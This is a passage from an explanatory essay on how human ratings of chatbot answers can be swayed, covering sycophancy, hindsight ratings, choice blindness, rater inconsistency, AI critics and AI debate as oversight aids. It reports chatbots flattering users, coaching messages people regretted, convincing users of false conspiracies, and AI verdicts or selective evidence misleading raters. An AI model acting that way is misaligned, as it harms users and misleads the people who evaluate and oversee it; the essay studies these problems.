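These studies are easier to reconcile given what each one compared. People preferred a supportive chatbot to one that condemned their actions, and an ordinary chatbot to a more independent one. But they didn't prefer a very sycophantic chatbot to an ordinary one, which already agreed with them a lot. Relying on users' approval may therefore guard reasonably well against extreme flattery, but still discourage developers from making a chatbot more willing to disagree.

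### Is a later rating a better measurement?

Defenders of the measurement view can accept the shopping results. They can argue that the first rating was a poor measurement of something real and that the hindsight rating is a better one, because the same person is answering the same question with more evidence. A doctor does much the same when revising a diagnosis after test results arrive.

Liang and colleagues provide mathematical support for this reply. Suppose that benefits arrive in steps, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If a rater sees the outcomes up to step N, the comparison between two chatbots can be off by at most

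γ^(N+1) × (highest benefit per step − lowest benefit per step) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 at step 0, when ordinary immediate ratings are given. It falls to about 0.8 after 30 steps and 0.03 after 60. So if raters wait long enough, the consequences they haven't seen hardly matter. But this assumes that raters observe what happened and value it correctly.

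Supporters of the effect view can answer that a later verdict is also a state of mind with its own causes. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases from real conversations with Claude in which users had sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These users would have corrected a favorable first rating in hindsight.

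In about 50 other cases, users came to believe elaborate false stories, such as conspiracies against them, and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most still believed the stories afterwards, despite losing money or friends. If asked to rate the chatbot's answers in hindsight, they might well have approved of them again. The study could find regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, so these cases don't show how common regret or continued approval is.

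People may also fail to connect a consequence with its cause. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 set of studies comparing agreeable chatbots with neutral ones, describes a harm of this kind. A user who starts to find friends tiring may blame the friends and keep rating the chatbot highly.

Some errors in hindsight ratings are less serious because they come from bad luck. If a chatbot correctly says that a train is nearly always on time and it is late that day, an annoyed traveler may rate the advice unfairly low. Such errors average out over many journeys, unlike those caused by a false belief that the chatbot has given to many users.

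A hindsight rating can therefore be an effect and still be a good measurement, if the person learns the outcome in a way that the chatbot's answer can't influence. A buyer can look up the television's resolution, whatever the chatbot said about it. But a customer who is told that no television has 8K, and goes home without one, may never find out that the claim was false. And if a chatbot has convinced someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may take their friend's silence as further proof.

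## Whether more careful rating turns a reaction into an assessment

Developers often can't wait to see what an answer leads to, but they can give raters more time, evidence or help. This should make ratings more accurate if they are poor measurements. But if a persuasive answer can sway any reader, extra care may only make raters more certain of whatever persuaded them, and an AI that helps them may sway them too. An aid is useful only if it makes ratings depend more on facts the answer can't change, without itself persuading raters of something false.

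### How firm an ordinary choice is

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when an answer they have just chosen is swapped for another. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the public dataset described earlier. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed a single answer and asked the workers why they had chosen it. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected, under a heading that described it as their choice.

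People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. In one example of what psychologists call choice blindness, a participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they defended the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

But people may notice a swap and not mention it. In a similar experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between color photographs. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time but correctly identified 84% afterwards. Of the ten who never mentioned one, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment with black-and-white photographs of faces, people identified only 43% afterwards, so people who don't mention a swap haven't always noticed it.

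Wu also found signs that the original choice still affected people after the swap. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the reasons people gave fitted the answer they had first chosen, and in 21% they fitted the one on the screen. Most of the other reasons were too vague to match with either.

The experiment shows that people rarely object when someone misreports their choice, and that their stated reasons can be unreliable. It doesn't show that they chose at random, because Wu didn't ask them to choose again. Reward models learn from people's choices, not their reasons. Wu also notes that professional annotation tools often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

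Wu also found that participants agreed with the choices already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is more worrying for training. Large numbers of votes can still give stable results. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between early and final vote margins for pairs of models on Arena. But a bias that most voters share would be just as stable.

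### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were, both on scales up to 100. The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 for harm, but rated much the same request in different words as 0.

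They sort responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Two ratings by one person | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but has to answer | 10 and 100 for an ordinary greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion from whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
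| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task, or the task is badly designed | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Use it for training |

In PRISM, the researchers classified 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to identical answers. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency.

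In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's detailed results, the more consistent half of the raters judged more severely, with ratings averaging 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's summary gives the change as about 13 points.

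We also don't know whether the consistent raters were right, because the dataset has no correct answers to check their ratings against. The scale may explain part of the gap, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

A preference formed while reading can still be informative. Nobody has an opinion about two answers before seeing them, and a visitor who worked out the areas of the cake pans would have reached a new but well-founded verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which developers can reasonably use. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1.

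Asking raters the same question twice can reveal ratings that carry no information, but a rater who always chooses the more confident answer will pass that test.

### Time, practice and expertise

Extra time helps if raters use it to find information that could change their minds. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the researchers knew which was correct. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

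Participants who received no further help got 74% of the questions right. GPT-4 got 75% right, so the participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research.

Participants trusted GPT-4's wrong answers less than its right ones. But searching the web made them more confident in its answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" concluded that it must be correct. GPT-4's answer could influence what people looked for and how they interpreted what they found.

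The other half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They did no better, getting 73% correct. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these research questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

Practice may help more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Google DeepMind had crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Their unaided accuracy, measured against labels from high-quality human raters, rose from 75.1% in an early round to 82.7% in a later one, when the pool of raters had more experience. The rounds took place at different times, so practice may not be the only cause. In the early round, taking a majority vote among several raters also raised accuracy, to 80.6%.

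Expertise can make raters less easily swayed by an answer's length and number of citations. The researchers who voted on SciArena gave little weight to the number of citations, for which Zhao and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 for the public on Search Arena. The coefficient for length was 0.141 on SciArena and 0.33 on Search Arena. The two sites handle different questions and formats, so expertise may explain only part of these differences.

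But expert judgment isn't always what a developer needs. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply had validated the other person's feelings or shown understanding. Experts may recognize poor technique more reliably than crowdworkers, but on the mixed view, only the person receiving the reply can say whether they felt understood.

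### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also built an AI assistant that searched the web for evidence about each sentence, and they tested different ways of showing its work. They focused on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. Its verdicts on these were right about 60% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters.

Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations were 73.3% accurate. When the assistant's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

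When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, raters were 86% accurate on the sentences it had judged correctly. But they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They were persuaded by the verdict whether or not it was right, whereas with only the quotations they had to draw their own conclusions.

Neither the original answer nor the assistant can alter a quotation copied word for word from a website. But the assistant chose which quotations to show, so it could still mislead by leaving out contrary evidence, as the WebGPT team feared its model might. Raters also need to read the source, and the votes for irrelevant citations on Search Arena suggest that many don't. Raters in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) did penalize answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists,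 but they could see that problem without opening a source.

By the later round, when the raters had more experience, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Raters who can already find good evidence have less to gain from an assistant, and trusting it can still make them less accurate.

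Having raters check only the difficult cases can also make better use of their effort. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. When the researchers kept its confident verdicts and gave the sentences it was unsure about to raters who had quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Criteria written before the answers

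Raters can decide what a good answer needs before they see one. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without looking at the answers. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies a need for rest breaks and accessible routes. A rater who already has rest breaks on the list will check for them even if the answer is otherwise persuasive.

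The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They measured an AI judge's accuracy by how often it agreed with the human preferences recorded in the benchmark. Judges without explicit criteria generally did no better than guessing, and those that wrote their own criteria reached about 58% accuracy. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the experts' criteria than with criteria written by a model. The comparison shows that the quality of the criteria matters a great deal to an AI judge, but it doesn't measure how much good criteria would help human raters.

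Adding criteria doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an AI judge checked whether answers were faithful to their source texts. Without a checklist, it accepted 81% of the faithful answers and caught 88% of the answers with invented content. With a ten-item checklist, it accepted only 41% of the faithful answers and caught 95% of the others. People might use a long checklist more sensibly, but they too could reject a sound answer over a minor item.

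A rater who has criteria knows what to look for, but still has to decide whether the answer meets them. A customer can write down in advance that the chatbot must correctly identify which televisions have 8K, and still believe a false claim that one of them does. This may be why asking separately about accuracy didn't help Wu and Aji's crowdworkers.

### Help from another model

An AI critic can point to a possible error that the rater would have missed. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to critique computer code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

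But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A reviewer can often check a criticism of code by running the program, so the verdict can depend on what the program does rather than on how convincing the criticism sounds.

People find errors less reliably when they have no such test. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed marked errors in translations, including false marks that the researchers had added. On average they removed most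 of the false marks, but a minority of raters often left them in.

The people who need help most may also be the easiest to mislead. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small exercise in which experts saw a model's reasons for disagreeing with them. They deferred to the model more often on topics further from their own specialty. Deferring is sensible if the model knows more than they do, but experts are also less able to judge whether it does on those topics.

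According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who were more skeptical of AI overlooked fewer errors in its suggestions. People also made fewer corrections when they had to enter the right value for each suggestion they rejected, presumably because agreeing took less work.

### An earlier success reconsidered

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for the factual questions: people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model.

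Suppose, for example, that a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, which gives 55% correct. The model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they will get 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. The pair does better than either alone, although the person has not examined any of the model's arguments and notices none of its mistakes on the 60% of questions they copied.

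In the reanalysis, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one. They did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. We would expect this if conversation added little, but it isn't proof, because people probably talk longer about harder questions.

The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of the experiment, which used questions about long stories. Participants had only five minutes and couldn't read the whole story, so few would have known the answers already. Conversation length wasn't significantly related to accuracy there, and cross-examination may have helped.

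### Hearing two opposed arguments

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, including those the judge wouldn't have found. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

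Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned claim, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, people questioned a single model that defended either the true or the false claim. Some people who read a debate then discussed it in small groups. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
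|---|---|---|
| Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| The same people after the discussion | – | 62.2% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

If the debate had only confused people and made them choose at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, which is more than half of the rise to 57.6%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. But the people who later joined discussions had read the same kind of debate, and their accuracy before talking to each other was 63.0%, which is clearly above chance.

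Discussion did not improve that result. Voting produced the highest accuracy, probably because it cancels some individual mistakes. Of the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments, but these high-confidence judgments made up only 28% of the total.

Debate may also make people less likely to abandon a right answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views who judged claims about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with a debate, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single advocate. This fits the earlier finding by Palod and colleagues that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides.

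Other experiments found less benefit. When Jain and colleagues showed raters one argument for each verdict, with evidence, the raters were about as accurate as they were without help. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to an older OpenAI model, which was right 75% of the time by itself. The people were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw an argument for each option.

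These results are hard to compare with Carro and colleagues' because the methods were tested against different alternatives. In Carro and colleagues' study, the single advocate defended the false claim in half of the cases, so trusting it was no better than guessing at random. An ordinary chatbot chooses its own answer and is usually right, so it is hard to do better than simply trusting it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using such a method had done better than people who were just given the answer a leading model had chosen.

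A judge may also check less when someone else seems to be checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge still verified what it read. One judge verified claims in 67% to 82% of cases with a single advocate but only 16% to 31% when a critic took part. It would be worth testing whether people do the same.

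Debate can correct a mistake most easily when one side can point to something the judge can check. If a second chatbot tells the visitor with the cake pans to multiply 9 by 13, the visitor can do so and see the error. But a customer who hears from a second chatbot that the television doesn't have 8K is left with two conflicting claims and may believe the one that sounds better. A link to the manufacturer's specifications would help the customer much more than another argument.
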